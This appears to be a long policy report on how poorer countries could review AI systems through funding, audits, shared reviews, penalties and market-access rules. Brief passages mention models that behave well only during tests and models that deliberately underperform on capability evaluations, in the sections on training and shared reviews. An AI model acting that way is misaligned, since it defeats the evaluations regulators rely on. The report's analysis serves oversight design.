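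Model laws and toolkits are easy to copy, and a law can last for decades once parliament passes it, but many biosafety drafts were never passed. A drafting project for AI should therefore involve the ministers who control the parliamentary timetable from the start, or rely on a regulator that already has the power to impose the review duty, as Uduimoh and colleagues suggest for Nigeria's central bank.

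The ozone units have survived for more than three decades, but the fund has paid for them throughout, so nobody knows how many would survive without it. Donors usually want a project to become self-supporting within a few years. Permanent support may be a more realistic plan for an office that reviews imported technology for a very poor country. A middle-income country could take over the salaries gradually, say a fifth more each year, which would show early whether its finance ministry was willing to pay.

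### Current aid for AI

A lot of money is now going into AI for poorer countries, but very little of it pays for reviews. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that dedicated funding for AI in international development comes to $350–600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions. As far as they know, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its grants. The World Bank's environmental and social rules for borrowers require assessments of many other risks but contain no reference to AI.

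| Programme | Money | What it pays for | Does it fund evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | $400 million at its launch in 2025; target of $2.5 billion over five years | Public-interest AI | Not as a condition of its grants |
| Humanity AI (ten foundations) | $500 million over five years | Public-interest AI | Not as a condition of its grants |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $73.5 million | 144 organisations | Not as a condition of its grants |
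| FAIR Forward (German government) | No separate figure for assessments | AI projects in Africa and Asia | Yes, thirteen light assessments |
| fAIr LAC (Inter-American Development Bank) | No separate figure for audits | Responsible AI in Latin America | Yes, including one published audit |

According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the first three programmes have so far funded work such as policy research, advocacy, journalism and AI literacy. This work may build public demand for reviews, but it does not train anyone to conduct them.

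The United Nations has mostly set goals. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on cooperation in AI capacity-building but attached no money to it. In February 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global fund, with a $3 billion target, to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. These would help reviewers, but a government could spend its whole share on adopting AI rather than checking it.

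In November 2023, the United Kingdom and its partners announced £80 million for AI in international development, mainly in Africa. The funding is meant to support university laboratories and help at least ten countries with regulation, among other aims. It could help train future assessors, but it is not set aside for reviews.

The international network of national AI institutes has more of the right skills. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the institutes' average budget at $10 million, with a few dozen staff each. Budgets vary widely, and the UK started its institute with £100 million. Kenya and Singapore are the only members from the regions Galdon Clavell and Magaard studied. The institutes focus on the dangers of frontier models, so they are poorly placed to help a ministry test a welfare system.

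The German scheme is the most useful model here. Its assessors reached most projects early, when changes were easy to make. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, they recommended a better balance of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any data became public. The assessors have published their method, so other teams can use it. But developers gained no certificate, contract or further grant, even if they followed every recommendation, and whether they acted depended on their own goodwill and resources.

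Funding small review offices in many countries would not take a large share of existing aid. If an office with five assessors costs $400,000 a year, including computing, sixty would cost $24 million, or 4–7% of the estimated annual funding for AI in development. These offices could run local tests, read vendors' evidence and refuse systems submitted without any, though they could not evaluate frontier models for biological weapons risks.

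### Rewarding delay

Aid can reward governments for not complying. If setting up an authority costs a government $300,000, and a donor will give $400,000 next year to any country that still lacks one, the government is better off waiting. Late deadlines can have a similar effect. The ozone treaty based developing countries' CFC limits on their consumption in 1995–97, several years after the method was announced, so a country that used more CFCs in those years received a higher limit.

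The ozone fund limited this problem by refusing to pay to convert capacity installed after July 1995, so a company that built a CFC factory later would have to replace it at its own expense. An AI fund could likewise help with reviews of systems in use before the law passed, and expect buyers of later systems to include the review in the price. It could also pay governments that act early as much as those that act late. That would cost more, since some of the money would go to governments that would have acted anyway, but it would remove the reason to wait.

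### Losing trained staff

Governments also lose trained staff to employers that pay more. If a government trains ten AI assessors and 30% of those remaining leave each year, it will have about seven after one year and three or four after three. A single course therefore cannot sustain an assessment office, but recruiting and training three people a year would keep it at about ten. The problem is milder in biosafety, because seed companies compete much less for regulators' staff than AI companies compete for engineers. The protocol's statistics don't show these losses, since they count how many people a country has trained, not how many still work there.

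A trained assessor who leaves for a local bank may still benefit the country by helping the bank review the AI systems it buys, but the country that paid for the training gets nothing back if the assessor joins a developer in California. Governments can ask trainees to stay for two or three years, though a long commitment may put off the best applicants. Better pay helps more, which is another reason to spend aid on salaries before workshops.

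### Training that goes out of date

AI may change faster than anyone can train assessors. Even in biosafety, a slower field, the methods have fallen behind. Risk assessment developed around crops and leaves large gaps for newer kinds of organism, according to Lim (2025), in *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop*, written for an advocacy group that favours strict rules. Many countries had asked for more guidance for years, but a small minority led by Panama blocked it at a meeting in October 2025. The parties adopted a decision on risk assessment a year later, according to the CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). An AI treaty that needed every party's agreement to update its tests would be too slow to keep up with AI.

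How quickly training dates depends on what it teaches. A course on one model's weaknesses may be useless within a year, but knowing how to choose test cases, calculate an error rate or check what a system predicts stays useful much longer. For example, officials presented the scores of the child-welfare model in the unreleased audit as a child's risk of harm, when the model actually predicted whether the authorities would separate the child from the family. The developers had chosen that outcome because the model could predict it best, although many children in danger are never separated from their families. An auditor who learned to look for this mistake in 2019 could still find it in a system built on a 2026 model. Training in frontier evaluation dates faster, because new models bring new abilities and new ways to behave well only during tests. The few people who do that work need to keep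 practising on current models, which a training course cannot offer in a country without access to them.

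## How outside assessors and shared reviews fill the gap

A regulator without assessors of its own can order the firm to hire an independent auditor, or use a review that another government or an international body has already done. Either way it avoids most of the work, but it needs some reason to believe the result.

### Why paid auditors become lenient

Under most audit rules, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose an auditor charges a developer $200,000 a year and expects to keep the contract for five years. In the first year, it finds that the developer skipped a promised test. If the auditor reports this, the developer can hire someone else the next year, so the auditor risks losing $800,000 in later fees.

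Other developers will also hear which auditors cause trouble, and lenient ones will win more work even if nobody offers a bribe. An auditor who knows the report's conclusions in advance can do less testing and charge less, so strict auditors have to cut their prices or lose clients.

### The Gujarat trial

In 2009, highly polluting plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had to submit a yearly pollution audit by a certified outside firm, as a court order had required since 1996. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants chose their auditors and paid them about $480 on average for work that cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical plant, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements.

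Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
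2. A central fund, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings (these were the "back-checks").
4. In the second year, the fee ranged from $700 to $1,050, depending on how closely an auditor's readings had matched the back-checks.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
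| Back-check dust readings in the same narrow band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Plants that filed an audit, first year | 74% | 70% |
| Plants that filed an audit, second year | 64% | 70% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of dust readings as above the limit, while back-checks found that 59% were. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors.

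Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. It is less certain than the effect on honesty, since it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial. An AI authority with no such power might get honest audits without any change in developers' behavior.

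The last two rows of the table matter most for missing reviews. The new rules made audits more accurate, but the differences in filing were small enough to be due to chance. Plants that filed nothing usually claimed the audit rule did not cover them, much as employers do in New York. Better incentives for auditors cannot help when a firm never accepts that it needs an audit.

The trial introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show which of them worked. Some evidence suggests that the checking and the bonus both mattered. The pollution auditors reported rose sharply when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently had a back-check became more accurate even at plants under the old rules.

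Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and fixed fees across the state in 2015, after waiting three years for the court's approval. But in 2019 it was still not repeating auditors' readings on site, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests that money, staff or the influence of existing auditors may have been obstacles. The omission is a little worrying, because a regulator with little money may copy the cheap parts of a design and leave out the checks that keep auditors honest. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the scheme and changed nothing, partly because they had no existing auditors to assign.

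### Illinois keeps the old arrangement

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require each large frontier developer to choose and pay an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor therefore earns the same fee that year whatever it finds, but the developer can still hire someone else the next year. Some of the safeguards are weaker than the ones that failed in Gujarat. Illinois does not certify auditors or limit how long one may serve the same developer, and the Act's civil penalties apply to developers but not to auditors who sign false reports.

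The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The lead auditor must also sign the report, which has improved results in financial auditing. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for access, but the Act lets the developer redact what they see too, so an official who suspects an audit was lenient may struggle to check it.

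*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own published framework, not whether the framework is adequate. A clean audit will therefore not mean that a model is safe. Some developers promise only that they "may" seek outside advice, which gives an auditor nothing to check. An auditor would probably have asked about the risk ratings missing from OpenAI's 2026 releases, because OpenAI had promised them in precise terms. But in an annual audit, that question could have come months after the models were in use.

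Illinois could fix the payment problem by building on the Act, which already makes large developers share the state's cost of administering it. Legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the state assign the auditors. The state could also pay a second auditor to repeat part of the work. If a random 20% of audits were rechecked, an auditor who falsified one would have an 80% chance of going undetected, but one who falsified ten would have only an 11% chance.

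Random assignment would do less in Illinois than in Gujarat, because there are so few large developers. An auditor would soon be assigned to the same company again, and the auditor's staff might hope to work there. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also discusses having auditors paid by insurers, an industry levy or a regulator's fund, but recommends none of these yet because there is so little evidence. The Gujarat trial provides some of the best evidence available, but its auditors measured pollutants against fixed legal limits. Two competent AI auditors can honestly disagree, so a mismatch between their findings would be weaker evidence of cheating.

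### Finding auditors for frontier models

Industry groups opposed the Illinois audit partly because there were no certified auditors to do it. A column in The Korea Times (2026) describes what the possible auditors lack. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written framework, but their methods do not yet draw on knowledge of frontier models. Specialist laboratories have that knowledge, but they test models and do not certify that a company has followed its rules. Many also do research with the companies they would audit. Illinois bars auditors only from having a financial interest in the company, so it might allow a research partnership even if that makes an auditor reluctant to criticise.

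Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. Whether that is enough depends on the type of audit. If ten developers each needed eight auditors for three months a year, the audits would take 20 person-years, which the field could probably supply, especially with help from accounting firms. If each developer also released six models a year, and every release needed six testers for two months, the testing would take another 60 person-years and require much scarcer skills. Illinois has chosen the first type, which is more feasible but reveals less about any particular model.

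A shortage of assessors can also excuse a developer from outside review. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models expects signatories to use independent evaluators, but only if they can find qualified ones. A developer that searches halfheartedly may therefore comply without using one.

The word "audit" also covers very different amounts of scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to conduct audits at the top two levels. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, but the proposal is more credible because they are frank about what auditors can't yet do.

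Access is a weak point of voluntary evaluation. Developers negotiate a separate confidential contract with each evaluator, and an evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may not get access to the next model. Illinois improves on this by giving auditors a right to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require auditors to read this material on its premises and may restrict their notes. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for a second auditor to repeat the work.

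Liability has to deter careless auditors without scaring off careful ones. A tester who tries to make a model attack a computer may break the developer's terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith testing, provided the auditor follows established practice. Without that condition, an auditor could be careless without penalty. Lawsuits alone are a poor deterrent. The Illinois Act defines a catastrophic risk partly by damage above $1 billion, which a laboratory with 30 employees could never pay, though it could lose its licence.

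No such licence currently exists. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation and a body that inspects auditors and can remove them. Their model is the board the United States created to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. Accreditation could shut out poorer countries. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, already has accredited certifiers, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that almost all the bodies behind it are in rich countries. An African government that required an accredited auditor would probably have to hire one from abroad. Certification under the standard also covers an organisation's procedures, not how its AI behaves.

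### How small medicines agencies borrow reviews

Medicines regulators have faced a similar shortage for decades. Assessing a drug takes chemists, doctors, statisticians and factory inspectors, and many countries have few of them. Their agencies often give weight to another regulator's assessment while still making their own decision, which is called reliance. Some go further and accept the other regulator's decision, which is called recognition.

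The World Health Organization supports reliance through prequalification, a programme that assesses medicines and vaccines mainly for use in poorer countries. Its collaborative registration procedure, which began in 2012, works like this:

1. WHO assesses the product and inspects the factory.
2. The manufacturer applies to a national agency and lets WHO share its full reports, which the agency must keep confidential.
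3. The agency confirms that the product is the same one and looks at local matters, such as the label and whether the medicine will survive the climate.
4. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, and it remains free to refuse.

Vincent Ahonkhai and colleagues at the Gates Foundation estimated in 2016 that a new product typically took four to seven years to get from its first submission, usually in a rich country, to approval in sub-Saharan Africa. Early registrations under the WHO procedure took a median of roughly three months. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes the original assessment and the time companies waited before applying in Africa, while the second covers only the last stage and excludes delays caused by the applicant. Companies also chose which products to submit. Still, a national agency clearly needs less time to read a finished report than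 to do the whole assessment itself.

Rich countries do this too, so reliance is not a sign of a failing agency. Since 2024 the United Kingdom has offered a 60-day route for some medicines already approved by one of seven trusted regulators, compared with 150 days for its ordinary national route. But a manufacturer that expects few sales in a small country may never apply for approval there, however quick the procedure.

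Sharing AI reviews could save a lot of work. Suppose a full review takes twelve person-months and ten countries want one. Ten separate reviews would take 120 person-months, while one shared review plus a one-month local check in each country would take 22.

### What an AI version would need

The main obstacle is that governments have few reviews to share. WHO runs a programme that produces its reports, but no comparable body approves AI models. In Europe, providers will do most assessments of stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, so a government that relied on one would often be relying on the seller. Notified bodies will do the rest, where providers can find one. An Illinois audit will show only whether a developer kept its promises.

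SB 315 does include a limited form of recognition. A developer can comply with the Illinois law by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, as long as the federal law requires independent audits that are at least as strict. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal law also breaks the Illinois law. Congress hasn't passed such a law yet, but the clause could be a model for countries that want to accept a foreign review while keeping the power to punish violations.

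Regulators would also need common tests. The international network of national AI institutes began joint testing in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a Meta model together. Singapore then led a larger exercise with Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, to test whether the models would help with crimes or invade privacy, and whether their safeguards could be bypassed.

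The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the scoring both varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes used both people and an AI model to judge the answers, and the two did not always agree. Uneven scoring can easily make results misleading. If a model gave harmful answers 5% of the time in both English and Telugu, but the automated judge caught 90% of them in English and only 60% in Telugu, the reported rates would be 4.5% and 3%, and the model would wrongly look safer in Telugu. The institutes concluded that they needed translations adapted to each culture, better-tested instructions for the AI judge and clearer guidance for the human judges.

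In a third exercise, announced in July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking, concentrating on how to run such tests rather than on the models' scores. After three exercises, they had learned a lot about why their results might differ, but they had not produced a test that one country could simply accept from another. For that, they would have to share at least the prompts, model settings, scoring rules, raw answers and final score.

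A regulator cannot decide what to do from a score alone, even a comparable one. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. A failed test is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best, since some models may underperform deliberately. A borrowed report should therefore explain how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

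Sharing results also requires the developer's consent or a law that overrides its refusal. WHO makes consent a condition of its procedure. AI evaluators' contracts usually restrict what they may disclose, so a government that funds or orders a review should ensure that the original contract lets it share the review with other regulators.

A regulator also needs to check that the model in use is the one that was tested. A tablet from the same factory stays much the same, but a developer can change a model overnight, or give one country different safeguards from another. If the regulator can hold a copy of the model, it can compare digital fingerprints of the files. Most customers reach a model over the internet and never see its files, and a regulator with the same access would have to compare the model's behaviour instead. Suppose the tested version refused 90% of a secret set of 200 dangerous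 requests. If the version on sale refuses fewer than 170, it has probably changed, because an unchanged model would refuse so few only about 1% of the time. A normal result would not prove that the two versions are identical, since a change might affect something the requests don't cover.

Some changes don't need a new review. The EU's code of practice has criteria for treating one model as "similarly safe" to another, and Brundage and colleagues think other countries will need similar criteria. They also argue that an audit should list the conditions under which its findings hold and should lapse automatically when those conditions change. A government would then know when to stop relying on the audit.

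The last part is the local check of language, use and law. A small regulator could run something close to the Nigerian test of fraud detectors. A lawyer would also need to check that local law allows the system's intended use. The regulator should choose the test cases itself, because a vendor that knows them in advance can prepare its product for them.

### The case against relying on others

A regulator that relies on another jurisdiction's reviews gets no help with systems that jurisdiction chose not to review. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud, as Uduimoh and colleagues note. Nigeria's central bank could therefore find that Europe has no assessments to share for fraud-detection systems, the product the bank most needs to check.

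The lender may also weigh risks differently. In 1999 a manufacturer withdrew a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, after it was linked to bowel obstruction in roughly one in 10,000 American infants. Few American children died of rotavirus, so withdrawing the vaccine there was reasonable. In poorer countries the virus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, and the vaccine would probably have prevented many more deaths than it caused. Governments still found it hard to use a product that the United States had abandoned, and replacements did not arrive until 2006. The same problem could arise with an AI tool that reads X-rays, which a country with plenty of radiologists might sensibly reject even though a district with none might be better off using it.

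Relying on other countries' reviews would also make many countries dependent on a few. All the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations set up in December 2025, are in the United States or the UK. If one of these governments cut its institute's budget, stopped publishing results or used them as a bargaining tool, the countries relying on it would have little warning. Political rivalry adds to the problem because Chinese and American restrictions on data and technology can keep foreign auditors away. Brundage and colleagues know of no outside testing of Chinese models before release, so countries that mainly use those models may have no reviews to rely on.

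Finally, authorities that rely on the same review all inherit its mistakes. Most aviation authorities accepted the US regulator's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX without examining it closely. The regulator had misjudged a flight-control system, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. After the second crash, many other authorities grounded the aircraft before the US did, and Europe's regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again. They could do this only because they had kept the power to disagree with the US regulator and some of the expertise needed to do so.

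When a lead reviewer misses a danger, every country relying on its review misses it too. If the lead reviewer misses it 20% of the time, adding a second reviewer with the same error rate and independent methods would cut the chance that both miss it to 4%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because evaluators tend to use similar tests. But a small regulator working alone might miss the danger far more often than 20% of the time, or never do a review. It would usually do better to use two foreign reviews, ideally from institutes with different methods, and assign its few staff to the local check.

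## How penalties and market access change behaviour

A fine deters a developer from skipping a review only if it is large compared with what the developer gains by skipping it, and likely enough to be imposed. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest of them. The EU's maximum fine rises with the size of the company. According to Stan, it is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

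| Developer's annual revenue | New York's maximum, first violation | As a share of revenue | 3% of turnover (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million | 0.2% | $15 million |
| $5 billion | $1 million | 0.02% | $150 million |
| $50 billion | $1 million | 0.002% | $1.5 billion |

A developer that expects not to be caught will discount these figures. For the largest developer in the table, a 10% chance of the maximum fine means an expected fine of $100,000 in New York and $150 million in the EU. At a 1% chance, the expected fines are $10,000 and $15 million.

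Suppose again that a new model would add 10% to a developer's revenue. Each week of delay then costs about 0.19% of a year's revenue. For the EU's maximum fine to outweigh a one-week delay, the developer must have at least a 6.4% chance of paying it. For a six-week delay, the chance must be at least 38%. These percentages are the same for large and small developers, because the fine and the cost of delay both grow with revenue. If the Commission usually fined a tenth of the maximum, the chance of being fined would have to be at least 64% to outweigh even a one-week delay.

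The calculation leaves out lawsuits and bad publicity, which may worry a developer more than the fine does. It also leaves out the Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the EU market. For a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a year of exclusion would cost nearly seven times the maximum fine. But European customers would lose the model too, so the developer may doubt that the Commission would restrict access.

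### Why more inspections may change little

If a regulator examines 30% of releases, recognises 70% of the missing reviews among them and fines half of the violators it finds, a developer that skips a review has about a 10% chance of being fined. Hiring more inspectors raises only the share of releases examined.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested extra inspections with the Gujarat pollution regulator that also took part in the auditor trial (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive at least the legal minimum number of visits, according to J-PAL's summary of the study. Each of these plants had one visit in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator could not choose which plants in the group got the extra visits. Inspections more than doubled,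 but compliance rose only slightly.

The regulator had been using its few inspectors better than the legal minimum would suggest. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Random visits found fewer of the extreme violators that it punished most harshly. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a visit the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra visits achieved little.

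An AI regulator would have much less information than a pollution regulator when choosing whom to inspect. A pollution inspector can see smoke or remember last year's readings, while New York City received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Targeting inspections helps only if the regulator has some idea where the violations are. Even in Gujarat, the regulator's information was poor, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. A new AI regulator might therefore start with mostly random checks to learn which kinds of firm skip reviews, then shift most of its visits to those firms. It would also have to punish the ordinary violations it found. If it fines only developers whose models have caused disasters, others will learn that they can skip reviews without being fined.

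### What tanker owners could not hide

Another approach is to change the rule so that violations are hard to hide. Oil tankers provide an unusually good comparison because two rules with the same purpose applied to the same ships. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) describes both.

The first limited how much oil a captain could pump into the sea with the dirty water from the tanks. Far from the coast, a tanker could release at most 60 litres of oil per mile, and at most 1/15,000th of its cargo capacity over a whole voyage without cargo. To enforce the per-mile limit, patrol ships and aircraft had to catch a tanker in the act, and only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute. Inspectors in an oil-exporting port could detect a breach of the total limit, since a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly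 dumped its oil. But exporting countries had little reason to carry out inspections that protected other countries' beaches.

The second rule required equipment, including separate ballast tanks on new ships. These cost $5 million per tanker and added $1,500 to each voyage. Careful handling under the first rule could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. The industry therefore preferred the first rule's discharge limits, and most shipping states opposed the equipment rule.

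Yet owners obeyed the equipment rule far more often. Both rules gave them strong financial reasons to cheat, so *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) attributes the difference to the rules' design. The $17,000 saving also went to the oil's owner, which was often not the company that ran the ship. This may help explain why so few captains acted on it.

Part of Mitchell's explanation is that the equipment rule prevented violations instead of punishing them. An owner who wanted a tanker without the required tanks needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society (a private body that certifies how ships are built) to approve it and an insurer to cover it. If any of them refused, the ship would never carry oil. Ports could also detain a tanker that was built without the tanks. Governments paid little for this because the surveyors, insurers and port inspectors already existed, and the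 low cost matters most to poor states.

Most AI rules resemble the discharge limits, since they require developers to behave well where few outsiders can watch. An equipment-style rule might forbid cloud companies to run a model above a certain size until an assessor has signed a certificate for it. The developer would then need someone else's cooperation to break the rule. But AI reviews have to be repeated, unlike the installation of ballast tanks, and a certificate does not show whether the assessor did the review well.

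The tanker rule also had a powerful sponsor, the United States. Shipping states accepted the rule largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost them even more. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how leadership on the issue passed from the United Kingdom, which had moderate influence, to the United States, which had far more and cared more about the result.

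### Lists that frighten banks

Port officials act against individual ships, while some international schemes target a whole country when its government supervises badly. This gives the government itself a reason to build a supervisory authority.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of about 40 members, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its evaluators grade each country's laws. In the years that the political scientist Julia Morse studied, a country that did badly on at least ten of the 16 most important standards became a candidate for public listing. FATF cannot fine anyone, and it does not ask for sanctions against most listed countries. Banks and investors read the list and decide that business in those countries is riskier.

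Morse reported in 2019 that listing significantly increased the number of countries that made terrorist financing a crime. This is among the best evidence that a warning to markets can change national law, although a government can pass such a law without prosecuting anyone under it.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that FATF listing cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. A separate study of bank messages found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad. FATF does not control these losses. A foreign bank that earns little in a poor country may close every account there because checking each customer would cost more than the business brings in. Families who live on money from relatives abroad then suffer because of their government's weak laws.

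In 2024, FATF changed its listing criteria to focus on its own members, other rich countries and those with large financial sectors. It now prioritises the least developed countries for listing only if they pose a significant risk. A list of countries with poor AI oversight could start with the same rule, since a country that trains no advanced models endangers few people outside its borders.

### Rating the regulator instead of the airline

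Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated the governments whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. Its inspectors check whether a country's aviation authority meets international standards, including whether it has enough qualified staff. If the authority fails, its airlines can keep their existing US flights but cannot add any, and US airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

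There appears to be no controlled study of how much the FAA's ratings improve countries' aviation oversight, but individual cases suggest that they can. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014, partly because it had too few full-time flight inspectors. India hired more and regained the top rating in April 2015. Mexico was downgraded in May 2021 and regained the top rating in September 2023.

Thailand took from December 2015 to April 2025 to regain its FAA safety rating. No Thai airline was flying to the United States when the FAA downgraded the country, so Thailand had little to lose. Also in 2015, the UN's aviation agency publicly flagged serious faults in how Thailand licensed its airlines, and Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights. Thailand cleared that warning in about two years. The difference in speed fits the idea that a government works fastest to regain a market its companies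 use, though the two assessments covered different things and the American one may have been harder to pass.

The ratings also penalise good airlines for their regulators' failings. Aeroméxico lost its joint ticket sales with Delta even though the FAA had found fault with the Mexican authority, not the airline. This is deliberate, to give the airline a reason to lobby for a better regulator. In a poor country, however, the ministry it lobbies may be unable to match what airlines pay inspectors. The ratings also put no pressure on the many countries whose airlines never fly to the United States.

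### A scientific finding before export

CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, comes closer to pre-deployment review. For the many species that trade could threaten, the exporting country's scientific authority must advise that the export will not harm the species' survival before another office can issue a permit. Customs officers in the importing country then check for the permit.

An exporting country may want the sale, so the treaty lets outsiders question its science. Expert committees pick species and countries where trade looks too high and ask those countries for evidence. If a country's answer is poor and it ignores the committees' recommendations, the treaty's standing committee can advise all parties to stop buying that species from that country. It can also recommend suspending trade more widely if a country has no adequate law or repeatedly fails to report.

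Some governments have reacted quickly. The committee recommended a trade suspension against Italy in 1992, and Italy improved its enforcement enough to have it lifted provisionally the next year. In March 2023, the treaty's secretariat announced a suspension against Mexico, which had failed to produce an adequate plan to protect the vaquita, a small porpoise that drowns in illegal fishing nets. Mexico submitted a better plan within about three weeks, and the suspension was lifted. The threat produced a plan quickly, but protecting the remaining vaquitas, of which there were only about ten, still required removing the nets.

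Poorer states can stay suspended from trade for much longer. Guinea lost its commercial trade for more than a decade, starting in 2013, after a scandal over great ape export permits. A long ban costs honest traders their income and may push some of the trade into smuggling. Many authorities also have little data on wild populations, so they can issue a finding on time without knowing whether it is right.

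An AI treaty of this kind would have the developer's home country certify each model before export. Importing countries would avoid most of the work, but they would depend on an authority in the United States or China that might favour its own country's companies. They would therefore need the right to question the evidence behind a certificate.

### Certifying countries for AI

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed combining several of these ideas in 2023, in a scheme they called jurisdictional certification:

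1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI and set up an international organisation.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's oversight meets the standards. It certifies countries, not companies or models.
3. Member states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They may also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.
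5. A country could have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate.

The fifth step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that a country can profit by trading with the target while others refuse. The scheme also needs far fewer international inspectors than a scheme that examines every model, because national authorities do most of the work.

Customs officers would struggle to enforce the third step. They can check an aircraft's registration or a parrot's permit, but a shirt looks the same whether or not an uncertified AI system planned its production. If the ban covered every such product, a clothing exporter in a poor country could lose its customers because its government had no AI authority. The members could limit this harm by restricting the ban to AI services and products that contain an AI system. They could also give a simple certificate to countries that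 train no advanced models and let those countries rely on foreign reviews.

Governments could try smaller versions without a new organisation, because public buyers, cloud companies and app stores already decide which systems reach large numbers of users.

| Who refuses access | When | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A government buyer | The seller has no acceptable review when it bids | Private use |
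| A cloud company | The developer has no certificate for a model it wants to run there | Models on the developer's own servers or in another country |
| An app store | A regulator orders or requests removal | Websites and downloaded models |

Procurement is the easiest place to start, because a buyer needs no new power to refuse a product. A hospital system that spends $20 million a year on software has more influence over a vendor than a ministry with a staff of three. A small country risks getting only one bid, or none. Several countries could reduce that risk by writing the same requirement into their tenders.

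Large models need a lot of computing power, and only a few cloud companies supply it, so those companies could stop an unreviewed model before anyone used it. But they have a conflict of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested heavily in the developers they would have to turn away, and Google trains its own models. So a regulator would need to inspect the cloud companies as well.

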